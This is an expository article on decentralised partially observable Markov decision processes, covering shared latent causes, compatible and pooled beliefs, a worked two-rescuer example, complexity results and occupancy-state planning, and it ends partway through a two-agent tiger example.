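# Decentralised partially observable decision processes and the assumption of a shared latent cause

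## Hidden states, private observations and three kinds of consistent belief

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team whose members share a goal but each see only part of the world. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, credit the formal definition to Bernstein and colleagues in 2002. Goldman and Zilberstein's examples include rovers on Mars that must run experiments on limited battery power before they meet, and software agents that have access to different servers and together answer one user's query. Each rover chooses its moves from its own readings, but all the readings come from one underlying situation, which the model represents by a single hidden variable, the global state.

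The members of a team can all hold beliefs about the same global state without agreeing, and beliefs that disagree can still fit together. Two robots, for example, can reason faultlessly from private readings of the same world and reach opposite conclusions. How closely a shared hidden state aligns a team's beliefs depends on how the observations arise from it. The ideas are easiest to see with one agent first.

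### One agent and one hidden state

The simplest relative of the Dec-POMDP is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single agent sees the full state. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate payoff. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

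Most agents do not see the state directly. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe a robot finding its way around a large office building. It sometimes overshoots when turning and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. They model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

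Kaelbling and colleagues give the agent a belief, which is a probability distribution over all the states given everything the agent has observed and done. A robot that acted on its latest observation alone would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Acting on its best guess about where it is would be better, but that guess doesn't include how uncertain the robot is, and a lost robot may do well to stop and look for a landmark. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it properly, nothing else in its past would improve its estimate of the current state.

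The agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule. After taking action a and observing o, its new probability for each state s′ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

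Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it west, and a wall at either end stops it. Before it looks, its probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It does not see the goal, so it sets the third probability to zero and rescales the rest, which gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, though it has never observed anything distinctive.

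### Two rescuers at two doors

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a very small team problem. A victim is behind the left door or the right door with equal probability. Two rescuers each receive a private signal, "left" or "right", which is correct with probability 0.8. Each must then enter a door without consulting the other, and they share one score, which penalises them for splitting up. A well-known forerunner is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which a single agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen as often as it likes, with a penalty each time, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Its best long-run plan is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. The rescuers cannot do this because each receives only one signal and cannot see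 the other's.

Take a rescuer who receives a left signal. Bayes' rule compares the two ways this can happen:

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{left signal}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

The answer matches the accuracy of the signal only because the two doors were equally likely at the start. If the rescuer had initially given the right door a probability of 0.9, the same left signal would have raised the left door's probability from 0.1 to only about 0.31.

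The two signals are related because both depend on the door. If the victim is on the left, both rescuers receive a left signal with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both receive a right signal with probability 0.04; each of the two ways of splitting has probability 0.16. If the victim is on the right, the 0.64 and 0.04 swap. Averaging over the doors gives 0.34 for two left signals, 0.34 for two right signals and 0.16 for each split. If the signals were independent, both would be left with probability 0.25. A rescuer with a left signal can therefore infer that the colleague's signal is also left with probability 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

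Now let somebody open the left door and find the victim. The probability that the colleague had a left signal is then 0.8, whatever signal the first rescuer had. The door was the only thing that connected the signals, and once it is known, neither signal carries any news about the other. In symbols, with o₁ and o₂ for the two signals,

$$P(o_1, o_2 \mid \text{door}) = P(o_1 \mid \text{door}) \times P(o_2 \mid \text{door})$$

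This is conditional independence: the signals are dependent taken by themselves and independent given the door.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach based a principle about causes on this pattern, and wrote that the common cause "screens off" its effects from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady sometimes fall ill on the same night, because they eat together and the food is sometimes tainted. With the encyclopedia's illustrative numbers, both are ill with probability 0.073, compared with 0.029 if the illnesses were independent. Once we know whether the food was tainted, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's. A shared latent cause is a hidden variable that all the agents have in common and that makes their observations independent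 once it is known, as the door does for the rescuers.

### Compatible, equal and pooled beliefs

The phrase "consistent beliefs" has more than one sense in writing about groups of agents. Game theorists take theirs from John Harsanyi, who derived every player's beliefs from a common prior, a single probability model that each player then conditions on private information. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, explains that beliefs are consistent in this sense when they differ only because the players have different information, not because they have different models of the world. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) propose replacing the term "common prior" with "consistency of beliefs", partly because a strong form of the property need not correspond to any one probability distribution when there are infinitely many possible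 states, a difficulty that does not arise with two doors and two signals.

Roboticists often mean something else by "consistent". *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) defines a team's beliefs as consistent when they rest on the same data. The two rescuers' beliefs are inconsistent by that standard from the moment their signals arrive, though they are consistent by Harsanyi's.

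Agents' beliefs are **compatible** if they can all be derived from one joint probability distribution over the state and the signals, even if the beliefs differ. They are **equal** if all the agents assign the same probabilities. The **pooled** belief is the belief that someone with all the agents' evidence would hold. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman compute it from what they call the full joint history, which contains every agent's actions and observations. For the rescuers, there are few enough possibilities to list.

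| Signals (rescuer 1, rescuer 2) | Probability | Rescuer 1's belief in "left" | Rescuer 2's belief in "left" | Pooled belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.34 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| left, right | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| right, left | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| right, right | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.059 |

The beliefs are always compatible, because one distribution generates the whole table. When the signals conflict, the beliefs are far apart, at 0.8 and 0.2, though neither rescuer has made a mistake. Someone who saw both signals would be back at 0.5, so each rescuer is fairly confident even though the team's combined evidence favours neither door. *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of communication to this kind of gap, since agents who observe different parts of the world hold different beliefs and can resolve one another's uncertainty by talking.

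When the signals match, which happens 68% of the time, the rescuers' beliefs are equal but still fall short of the pooled belief. Two left signals justify a belief of 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.941, but each rescuer stops at 0.8, not knowing that the other's signal points the same way. Two rescuers who ignored their signals would always hold equal beliefs, at 0.5 each. Agents who share a model and the same data must hold equal beliefs, but agents with equal beliefs may have different data, so having the same data is the stronger condition. If the rescuers exchanged signals, both would hold the pooled belief.

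Compatibility allows beliefs as far apart as 0.8 and 0.2, but it still rules out some patterns of belief. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) study which patterns could arise among agents who start with the same prior and update by Bayes' rule on some set of signals. The test for a single agent is that its beliefs, averaged over the signals it might receive, equal the prior. A rescuer whose belief is 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half passes, because the average is the prior of 0.5.

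With two agents there are further obstacles to compatibility. Suppose agent 1 gives an event probability 1/5 exactly on the occasions when agent 2 gives it 2/5. In any one distribution, the event has a single probability on those occasions, which cannot be both 1/5 and 2/5. This follows from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Compatibility depends on the whole pattern of beliefs, so a single night on which two rescuers disagree is no evidence against it. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) describes the requirement as being "compatible with Bayesian updating under common prior".

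### A global state is not yet a shared latent cause

In the two-rescuer problem, everything depends on one hidden fact, the door, and the rescuers' signals are independent once the door is known. A general Dec-POMDP also has a hidden state on which everything depends, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents' observations are independent given that state. Its observation kernel, the part of the model that links states to observations, gives the probability of each *joint* observation. Goldman and Zilberstein write it as the probability that the two agents see o₁ and o₂ together, and *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) likewise defines it as a map from joint actions and new states to distributions over joint observations. Neither definition requires this joint probability to be a product of one factor per agent. Garrido-Merchán deliberately leaves it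 unfactorised, on the ground that correlated observation noise is common, and notes that the rescuers' signals happen to factorise.

Independence of the agents' observations given the state has to be assumed. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman do so explicitly after setting out the rest of their model. Goldman and Zilberstein treat "independent observations" as a special class of problems and define it more strictly, so that each agent's observation depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. In other work the assumption is unstated but follows from the notation. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) presents its setting as a Dec-POMDP but defines each agent's observation as a function of the state and the agent's index. The state therefore determines every agent's observation, which makes the observations independent given the state.

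Suppose instead that both signals in the rescue come over a single radio relay, which sends both rescuers the correct door with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. The global state is still the door. Each rescuer's prior and signal accuracy are also unchanged, so a left signal still leads to a belief of 0.8. But two left signals are now the same message received twice, so the pooled belief is 0.8 instead of 0.941.

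The relay is one end of a range. Let q be the probability that both signals are correct, while each remains correct with probability 0.8. Both are then wrong with probability q − 0.6, and the pooled belief after two left signals is q/(2q − 0.6). The relay has q = 0.8, which gives a pooled belief of 0.8. Independent signals have q = 0.64, which gives 0.941. At the other end, q = 0.6, the signals are never both wrong, so two left signals make it certain that the victim is on the left. Two rescuers who each hold a belief of 0.8 could therefore have a pooled belief anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and neither their separate beliefs nor the existence of a single global state determines where in that range it falls.

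Making the state bigger can restore the independence. If the state records both which door hides the victim and whether the relay is garbling messages, it fixes both signals completely, and fixed signals are trivially independent. The shared latent cause in the relay story is therefore the pair of door and relay. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that when effects have two common causes, conditioning on only one leaves the effects correlated through the other.

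Philosophers disagree about whether a full enough description always exists. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8, by pure chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. Once the process has started, the two products appear together with probability 0.8, whereas independence would give 0.64, and by stipulation there is nothing further to condition on. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes the more modest point that even Reichenbach's principle does not claim that every common cause screens off its effects from each other.

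The rescue example also assumes that both rescuers use the same prior and the same figure for the accuracy of the signals. Suppose the relay sends them the same message and both know this, but one thinks the relay is accurate with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6. After a left signal, they assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the victim being behind the left door, on identical evidence. No common prior yields both numbers, so their beliefs are incompatible, even though there is one victim behind one door and one relay serving them both. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman rule this out by making the initial distribution part of the model and known to every agent.

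All of these assumptions hold at once in Garrido-Merchán's version of the problem, so it is hard to see what each contributes. Three questions arise when only some of them hold: whether a single global state is enough to make the team members' beliefs compatible, what would make those beliefs equal, and when the pooled belief can be recovered from the members' separate opinions. These questions apply to the Dec-POMDP, and are more pressing for models that give each agent its own hidden variables.

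## The Dec-POMDP model

A Dec-POMDP keeps the hidden state and noisy observations of the POMDP but divides the observing and the acting among several agents. For a team of n agents it consists of:

- a finite set S of global states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the initial state;
- a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, where one choice from every agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
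- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a single reward function R(s, a), which the whole team shares;
- a finite set of observations Oᵢ for each agent i, where one observation for every agent makes up a joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ);
- an observation kernel Z(o | s′, a), the probability of joint observation o when joint action a has led to state s′;
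- a horizon h, the number of time steps.

Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) describe the order of events in a step in "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*". Every agent chooses an action, the joint action earns the team R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with the probability given by T. The kernel then produces a joint observation, and each agent receives only its own component. No agent learns the state, the other agents' actions and observations, or the reward, unless its own observations reveal them.

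In this version the first observation arrives after the first action, whereas the two rescuers receive their signals before they choose a door. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) instead starts from a joint distribution over the initial state and the initial observations, which matches the rescuers' situation.

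An agent's policy πᵢ is a rule that assigns an action to each private history the agent might have. A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) contains one such rule per agent, and its value is the total reward it earns on average:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, b_0, \pi\right]$$

Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest value. Some definitions let each agent's policy depend only on its past observations, while others include its past actions. The two definitions are equivalent for deterministic policies, because an agent can work out its past actions from its policy and its observations.

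The team plans its joint policy together, and each agent then carries out its part separately. Goldman and Zilberstein defend this division by arguing that the obstacles to sharing information in cooperative systems rarely apply before the work starts. Planning together also makes the agents' beliefs compatible, as long as every agent knows the whole model and everyone's policy. The initial distribution, the transition function, the kernel and the joint policy define one probability distribution over everything that can happen, and each agent conditions it on its own private history. An agent that is wrong about a teammate's policy can hold incompatible beliefs, as the rescuers did when they disagreed about the relay's accuracy.

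### From team theory to the Dec-POMDP

Economists studied teams of this kind long before the model had its name. Sinha and colleagues trace the model to the team theory of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner (1955–1972) and to Hans Witsenhausen's work on decentralised control in the early 1970s. In team theory, the members have different information about the world, each makes a decision, and all share one payoff.

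Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, explain that the original theory dealt with a single round of decisions and treated each member's observation as a deterministic function of the state. Their multiagent team decision problem lets the state change over time in response to the team's actions, and replaces the deterministic functions with a joint probability of observations, an idea they borrowed from the single-agent POMDP.

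In the original team theory, the global state determines every member's observation, so it is a shared latent cause by construction. It must therefore contain every source of noise, including the static on each member's radio. When a joint probability over observations replaces this deterministic rule, the state need not include the noise, but the observations may then be correlated for reasons that the state does not record. Pynadath and Tambe say that the joint function splits into one function per agent only "in some cases".

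Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman extended single-agent planning to much the same model in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000), and named it the Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues published a longer version under the same title in 2002, which later work usually cites.

Neither group required the agents to hold equal beliefs. Earlier theories of teamwork required team members to reach mutual belief at certain moments. Pynadath and Tambe value mutual belief only for the reward it helps the team earn, and they deduct from that reward for the communication needed to reach it. They do assume that the model itself is common knowledge, so every agent believes the same model, believes that the others believe it, and so on.

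### Correlated and independent observations

The definition places very few restrictions on the observation kernel. Suppose the victim is behind the left door. The table gives the kernel for rescuers with separate signals, each correct with probability 0.8, and for rescuers who both depend on the single radio relay from the previous section.

| Signals (rescuer 1, rescuer 2) | Separate signals | Single relay |
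|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| left, right | 0.16 | 0 |
| right, left | 0.16 | 0 |
| right, right | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Both columns are valid kernels because each has non-negative entries that sum to 1. Only the first is a product of one factor per rescuer, so the door is a shared latent cause only in that column.

A factorised kernel makes the agents' latest observations independent given the new state and the joint action. Over several steps, their complete histories are independent only given the whole sequence of states and joint actions, so knowing the final state is not enough.

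Garrido-Merchán gives two reasons for leaving the kernel unfactorised. Correlated noise is common, and the general form still applies after the operations that theorists perform on the model. For example, a factorised kernel becomes unfactorised when a modeller simplifies the state by leaving out the relay's condition.

Researchers usually add the factorised form to save computation. For twenty agents with two possible signals each and two states, an unfactorised kernel has 2 × 2²⁰ entries, about two million, whereas separate tables for each agent have 80 entries in total. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) study large teams made up of a few groups of interchangeable agents. They report that if the agents in a group are also conditionally independent, a single representative can stand in for the whole group.

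Goldman and Zilberstein want to reduce worst-case difficulty, and their stricter definition excludes more than correlated noise. In one of their examples, two rovers carry flashlights, and whether one rover's light is on affects what the other can see. The rovers' observations could still be independent given the state and both rovers' actions, but they fail the stricter definition because one rover's action influences the other's observation. This influence can be useful, since a rover could signal with its light. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication, and a team that adopts their assumption gives it up. In return, if the agents' movements are also independent and their combined observations reveal the state, each agent needs to remember only its current part of the state and the time.

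### Neighbouring models

Changing who sees what, or who receives the reward, turns the Dec-POMDP into one of its neighbours.

If the agents share every action and observation as they act, the model is a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP). All the agents then hold the same belief, based on their pooled information, and the team can plan as if it were a single agent that chooses joint actions. If instead each agent sees the state directly, the model is a multiagent MDP (MMDP).

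In a decentralised MDP (Dec-MDP), the observations are still private, but together they must determine the state. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid. Each robot sees its own coordinates, so the two observations together determine the state, though neither robot knows where the other is. If the state also includes terrain that neither robot can sense, the problem is a general Dec-POMDP. In a Dec-MDP, the pooled belief is always certain, but the agents' separate beliefs can still be vague or far apart.

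A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) has the same parts as a Dec-POMDP except that each agent has its own reward function. If the two rescuers competed for a bonus, they would be playing a POSG. Such a game generally has no joint policy that is best for every agent, so theorists look for equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

| Model | Reward | Beliefs about the state | Difficulty at finite horizon |
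|---|---|---|---|
| MMDP | shared | all certain | polynomial in the number of states and joint actions |
| MPOMDP | shared | all equal to the pooled belief | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP | shared | may differ; pooled belief certain | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | shared | may differ; pooled belief may be uncertain | NEXP-complete |
| POSG | separate | may differ; pooled belief may be uncertain | NEXP-hard to find the best joint policy for the team |

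### What the two rescuers should do

In Garrido-Merchán's version of the rescue, the team receives 10 if both rescuers enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the other door, and a penalty p if they split up.

A planner who sees both signals never has to split the rescuers, so the penalty does not matter. The signals match with probability 0.68, and the planner then sends both rescuers through a door that is correct with probability 0.941, for an average score of 8.82. When the signals conflict, either door gives an average of 0, so the overall value is 0.68 × 8.82 = 6.0. The planner would do equally well by sending both rescuers through the door indicated by the first signal, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The second signal never leads to a better choice, although it makes the planner more confident when it agrees with the first.

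The rescuers themselves must each act on one signal. If both follow their signals, they are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04, and split with probability 0.32:

$$V_{\text{follow}} = 0.64 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 10 + 0.32\,p = 6 + 0.32\,p$$

When the rescuers follow their signals, they average 6 + 0.32p, where p is the penalty. With a penalty of −2 the average is 5.36, only 0.64 below the planner's. With a penalty of −20 it is −0.4, so the rescuers would do better to ignore their signals and agree beforehand on a fixed door, which gives an average of 0. The two strategies break even at p = −18.75.

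Each rescuer has four possible rules: always enter the left door, always enter the right door, follow the signal, or do the opposite. That makes sixteen joint policies. If one rescuer follows its signal while the other always enters one fixed door, the value is 3 + 0.5p, which is lower than when both follow their signals, for any negative penalty p. The remaining mixtures do worse still, so the best value is the larger of 6 + 0.32p and 0.

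When the penalty is −20, a rescuer with a right signal is 80% sure that the victim is on the right, and should still enter the left door if that is what the two agreed. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the cost of failing to coordinate, and not the quality of the information, decides whether private information is worth using. The comparison behind this conclusion holds the accuracy of the signals at 0.8 throughout, so it cannot show that accuracy is irrelevant. If each signal is correct with probability c, following gives

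$$V_{\text{follow}} = 10(2c - 1) + 2c(1 - c)\,p$$

Signals that are correct with probability 0.9 give an expected reward of 4.4 at a penalty of −20, and the break-even penalty moves to about −44. Whether to use the signals depends on both the penalty and their accuracy.

What the team can achieve also depends on how the signals are correlated. Two rescuers who depend on the single relay always receive the same message, so they never split if they follow it, and they score 6.0 whatever the penalty. They score higher than rescuers with separate signals, even though their pooled evidence is weaker. More generally, if both signals are correct with probability q while each remains correct with probability 0.8, following them gives 6 + (1.6 − 2q)p. The door, the prior and each rescuer's own belief are the same for every q, so together they do not determine what the team can achieve.

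The rescuers can also settle on a poor joint policy that neither can improve alone. At a penalty of −10, the value is 2.8 if both follow their signals and 0 if both always choose the same door. But if both have settled on the left door and only one starts to follow its signal, the value falls to −2. The fixed door is therefore an equilibrium even though a better joint policy exists. An optimal joint policy is always an equilibrium because the agents share a reward, so an agent that could gain by changing its own policy would raise the value for the whole team.

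### Why planning for a team is so hard

Listing every joint policy is easy when there are two agents and each makes one decision. Bernstein and colleagues studied how the difficulty grows in general by asking whether there is a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K. They assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

For one agent the question is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem. For two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions, which may be exponentially long, can be checked in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas most theorists believe this of PSPACE-complete problems but nobody has proved it. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems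 solvable in exponential time, as theorists expect, some Dec-POMDPs take more than exponential time to solve.

The problem belongs to NEXP. A joint policy is a table with an entry for each private history, and there are exponentially many histories. Given such a table, an algorithm can compute its value in exponential time by treating the team as a single agent that receives joint observations.

Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in NEXP by translating a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle consists of a set of square tile types, rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other, and an n × n board whose top-left square must hold a particular type. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill the board without breaking a rule. Because n is written in binary, a short description can specify a very large board.

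In their two-agent version, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team receives −1 in any of these cases, and 0 otherwise:

- the squares are the same and the tiles differ;
- the first square is the top-left one and its tile is not the required type;
- the squares are neighbours and the tiles may not sit together.

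Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of avoiding the −1 only if both answer from the same complete, correct tiling. A joint policy with an expected reward of 0 therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

For a board with 1,024 squares along each side, the process takes 40 steps, and each agent's policy needs an answer for more than a million squares. The model stays small because its state records only the relation between the squares the environment chose, such as whether they are equal or adjacent, and not the squares themselves. A few simple counters can track this relation as the digits arrive.

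An agent who saw both squares could look up two tiles that fit each other, without planning the whole board. The problem is hard because each agent must prepare for everything the other might have seen. Correlated noise does not contribute to the difficulty, since in this construction the state determines each agent's observation. The observation kernel therefore factorises, with the state as a shared latent cause, so assuming such a cause does not by itself make planning easier in the worst case.

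Joint observability does not lower the complexity either. The conference paper proves this for three agents by adding a third who sees the entire state but cannot affect it. Bernstein and colleagues settled the two-agent case in the 2002 version by having the agents name their tiles and then repeat the digits they received. Pynadath and Tambe show that free communication does lower the complexity, to PSPACE-complete, the same class as for a single agent.

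Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, cite earlier work showing that finding a solution guaranteed to be close to the best one is also intractable in general, and that the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case.

### How large a problem solvers can handle

The number of joint policies grows very quickly with the horizon. Over three steps, an agent that receives one of two observations after each action can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories when it chooses an action. With two actions it has 2⁷ = 128 policies, so two such agents have 16,384 joint policies. Four steps give about a billion, and five give more than 10¹⁸.

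Solvers avoid listing every joint policy. Peralez and colleagues use a central planner that works on a probability distribution over states and joint histories (the occupancy state) and chooses a decision rule for one agent at a time instead of for the whole team at once. Their experiments used a single processor core with a limit of one hour per problem. On two-agent benchmarks, including box pushing and the tiger problem, their method handled horizons of up to 100 steps. On box pushing at 100 steps it reached a value of 2,366, compared with 1,895 for the same algorithm when it chose all the rules together. With larger teams, it handled 10 steps with five agents on the tiger problem and with seven on the recycling benchmark. Agents that learned separately by trial and error did much worse on most problems. On the 100-step tiger problem they scored −165 at best, against 171 for the planner.

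The planner is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy only in the limit of unlimited running time, so a good score after an hour does not show how much better a team could do. Koops and colleagues compute upper bounds as well as policies, which makes that comparison possible. They get a bound by assuming that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals. This extra information cannot lower the best achievable value, just as the planner's 6.0 is an upper bound for the rescuers. Their policies use only each agent's most recent observations. On box pushing, these policies came within 1% of the bound for horizons up to 100. They report that their methods handle horizons more than ten times as long as exact solvers can.

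Sinha and colleagues restrict memory further. Each agent has a fixed number of memory states, and its policy maps the current observation and memory state to an action and a new memory state. The algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. Like the rescuers who always enter the left door, it can get stuck at a joint policy that no single agent can improve. In one example, two agents receive a reward of 2 if both take the first action, 6 if both take the second, and −10 if they differ. If each starts out taking the first action with probability 0.9, improving one policy at a time leads both to take the first action, for a reward of 2. Sinha and colleagues therefore give extra weight to high rewards early in the search and gradually remove it, which leads to a reward of 6 in this example. The method still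 guarantees only a policy that no single agent can improve. On several standard benchmarks it came close to the best known values despite the small memories, which suggests that those benchmarks do not require agents to remember much.

Some recent work studies Dec-POMDPs with special structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) covers robot problems with deterministic actions and observations, where the uncertainty comes mainly from the initial state. The kernel always factorises in such problems, as it did in the original team theory.

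Karabulut and Braun rely on symmetry instead. Twelve agents that each choose among eight policies have 8¹² joint policies, about 69 billion. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number following each policy matters, which leaves 50,388 cases. The computation needed to solve the model then grows polynomially with the number of agents, provided that the agents fall into a small, fixed number of groups. The method does not require a shared latent cause. Swapping the two rescuers' signals leaves every probability unchanged with either a single relay or separate signals, so both versions of the rescue have the necessary symmetry.

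## Why a belief about the world is not enough for a team

A single agent can discard its history once it has computed its belief about the state, but an agent in a team cannot, because the team's reward also depends on the teammates' actions, which are based on histories the agent has not seen.

Suppose that in the rescue, the single relay sends both signals on half of all nights, and they arrive through separate channels on the other half. A light on each rescuer's radio shows which kind of night it is. Each signal is still correct with probability 0.8, and the penalty for splitting up is −20. A rescuer whose signal points to the right-hand door gives that door a probability of 0.8 whatever the light shows. On a relay night, both rescuers should follow their signals, which scores 6. On a separate-channel night, following them would score −0.4, so the rescuers should enter a door they agreed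 on beforehand, such as the left one, which scores 0. The best action therefore depends on the kind of night, even though the rescuer's belief about the victim is the same on both.

Rescuers who use the light average 3 over all nights, while those who act only on their beliefs about the door average at most 2.8. With a penalty of −40, rescuers who use the light still average 3, but those who act only on their beliefs can do no better than 0. Someone working alone could ignore the light.

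### What a belief does for one agent

In control theory, an information state is a summary that can replace an agent's history. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) gives two requirements for such a summary. The agent must be able to compute it from what it knows. Given the next action, the summary must also predict the coming reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. In a single-agent problem, the agent's belief about the state meets both requirements. The agent's expected future reward depends on that belief and its future policy, but not on its past policy. The agent already knows which actions it took, so knowing the policy that chose them would add no information. A planner can therefore work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for one belief at a time.

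Mahajan and Mannan point out that a belief about the world is not enough for a team, because the future reward that one member expects depends on the other members' past and future strategies. Future strategies matter because the members act together, and past strategies matter because they determine what a teammate's behaviour reveals about what that teammate has seen.

According to Garrido-Merchán, the hidden variable for one team member is the global state together with every teammate's history. If the teammates' policies are fixed and known, the member faces an ordinary POMDP with this larger hidden variable and can keep a belief about it. But a planner who is still choosing everyone's policies cannot treat any of them as fixed. Each member's beliefs also include beliefs about what the others believe, and so on. Interactive POMDPs model this regress explicitly.

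### The occupancy state

One way around the difficulty is to have a single planner choose all the agents' rules in advance. In 2013, Oliehoek, in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, and Dibangoye and colleagues independently worked out what such a planner needs to track. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account. It defines the occupancy state ξ as the probability distribution over the global state and all the agents' private histories, given the initial distribution and the rules chosen so far.

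Let θ stand for a joint history, which contains one private history per agent, and let d be a joint decision rule, which gives each agent an action for each of its own histories. If the team uses d at time t, the next occupancy state is

$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s', (\theta, a, o)\big) = \mathbf{1}[a = d(\theta)] \sum_{s} \xi_t(s, \theta)\, T(s, a, s')\, Z(o \mid s', a)$$

The sum adds up the ways the world could reach state s′ and produce the joint observation o. The factor in front is 1 if a is the joint action that the rule prescribes after θ and 0 otherwise, so it removes every history in which some agent did not follow its rule.

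The planner works before anyone has observed anything, so it keeps every possible history, weighted by its probability. Its update therefore doesn't divide by the probability of the observation, as Bayes' rule for a single agent does. The current occupancy state and the chosen joint decision rule determine the next occupancy state. Dibangoye and colleagues use this to turn the Dec-POMDP into an MDP whose states are occupancy states, whose actions are joint decision rules and whose transitions are deterministic.

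On a separate-channel night, the occupancy state after the signals arrive has eight entries, one for each combination of door and signals. With the victim on the left, the entries are 0.32 for two left signals, 0.08 for each of the two mixed pairs and 0.02 for two right signals. The entries for the right door are the same with left and right swapped. On a relay night, the entries for the left door, in the same order, are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.1. The two occupancy states differ, even though each rescuer has the same belief about the door in both.

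An agent that knows the joint policy can derive its own belief from the occupancy state by keeping the entries that match its private history and rescaling them to sum to 1. For a rescuer with a left signal on a separate-channel night, those entries are 0.32 and 0.08 for the left door and 0.02 and 0.08 for the right door, so the rescuer's belief in the left door is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

During execution, each agent needs only its own policy, not the occupancy state. The occupancy state is the same whatever the agents observe, so it cannot replace an agent's memory of what happened.

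The occupancy state also gives the expected reward of any joint rule, which the planner finds by averaging over its entries. Dibangoye and colleagues use a two-agent version of the tiger problem, with treasure behind the second door and the same hearing accuracy of 0.85. The team receives −2 if both agents listen, 20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. Suppose both listen once, make independent errors, and then each open the door opposite the sound. Both are right with probability 0.7225, both wrong with probability 0.0225, and they open different doors with probability 0.255, so the average reward is

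$$0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 100 = -12.2$$

Each agent is 85% sure of the tiger's position, but listening again costs only 2.

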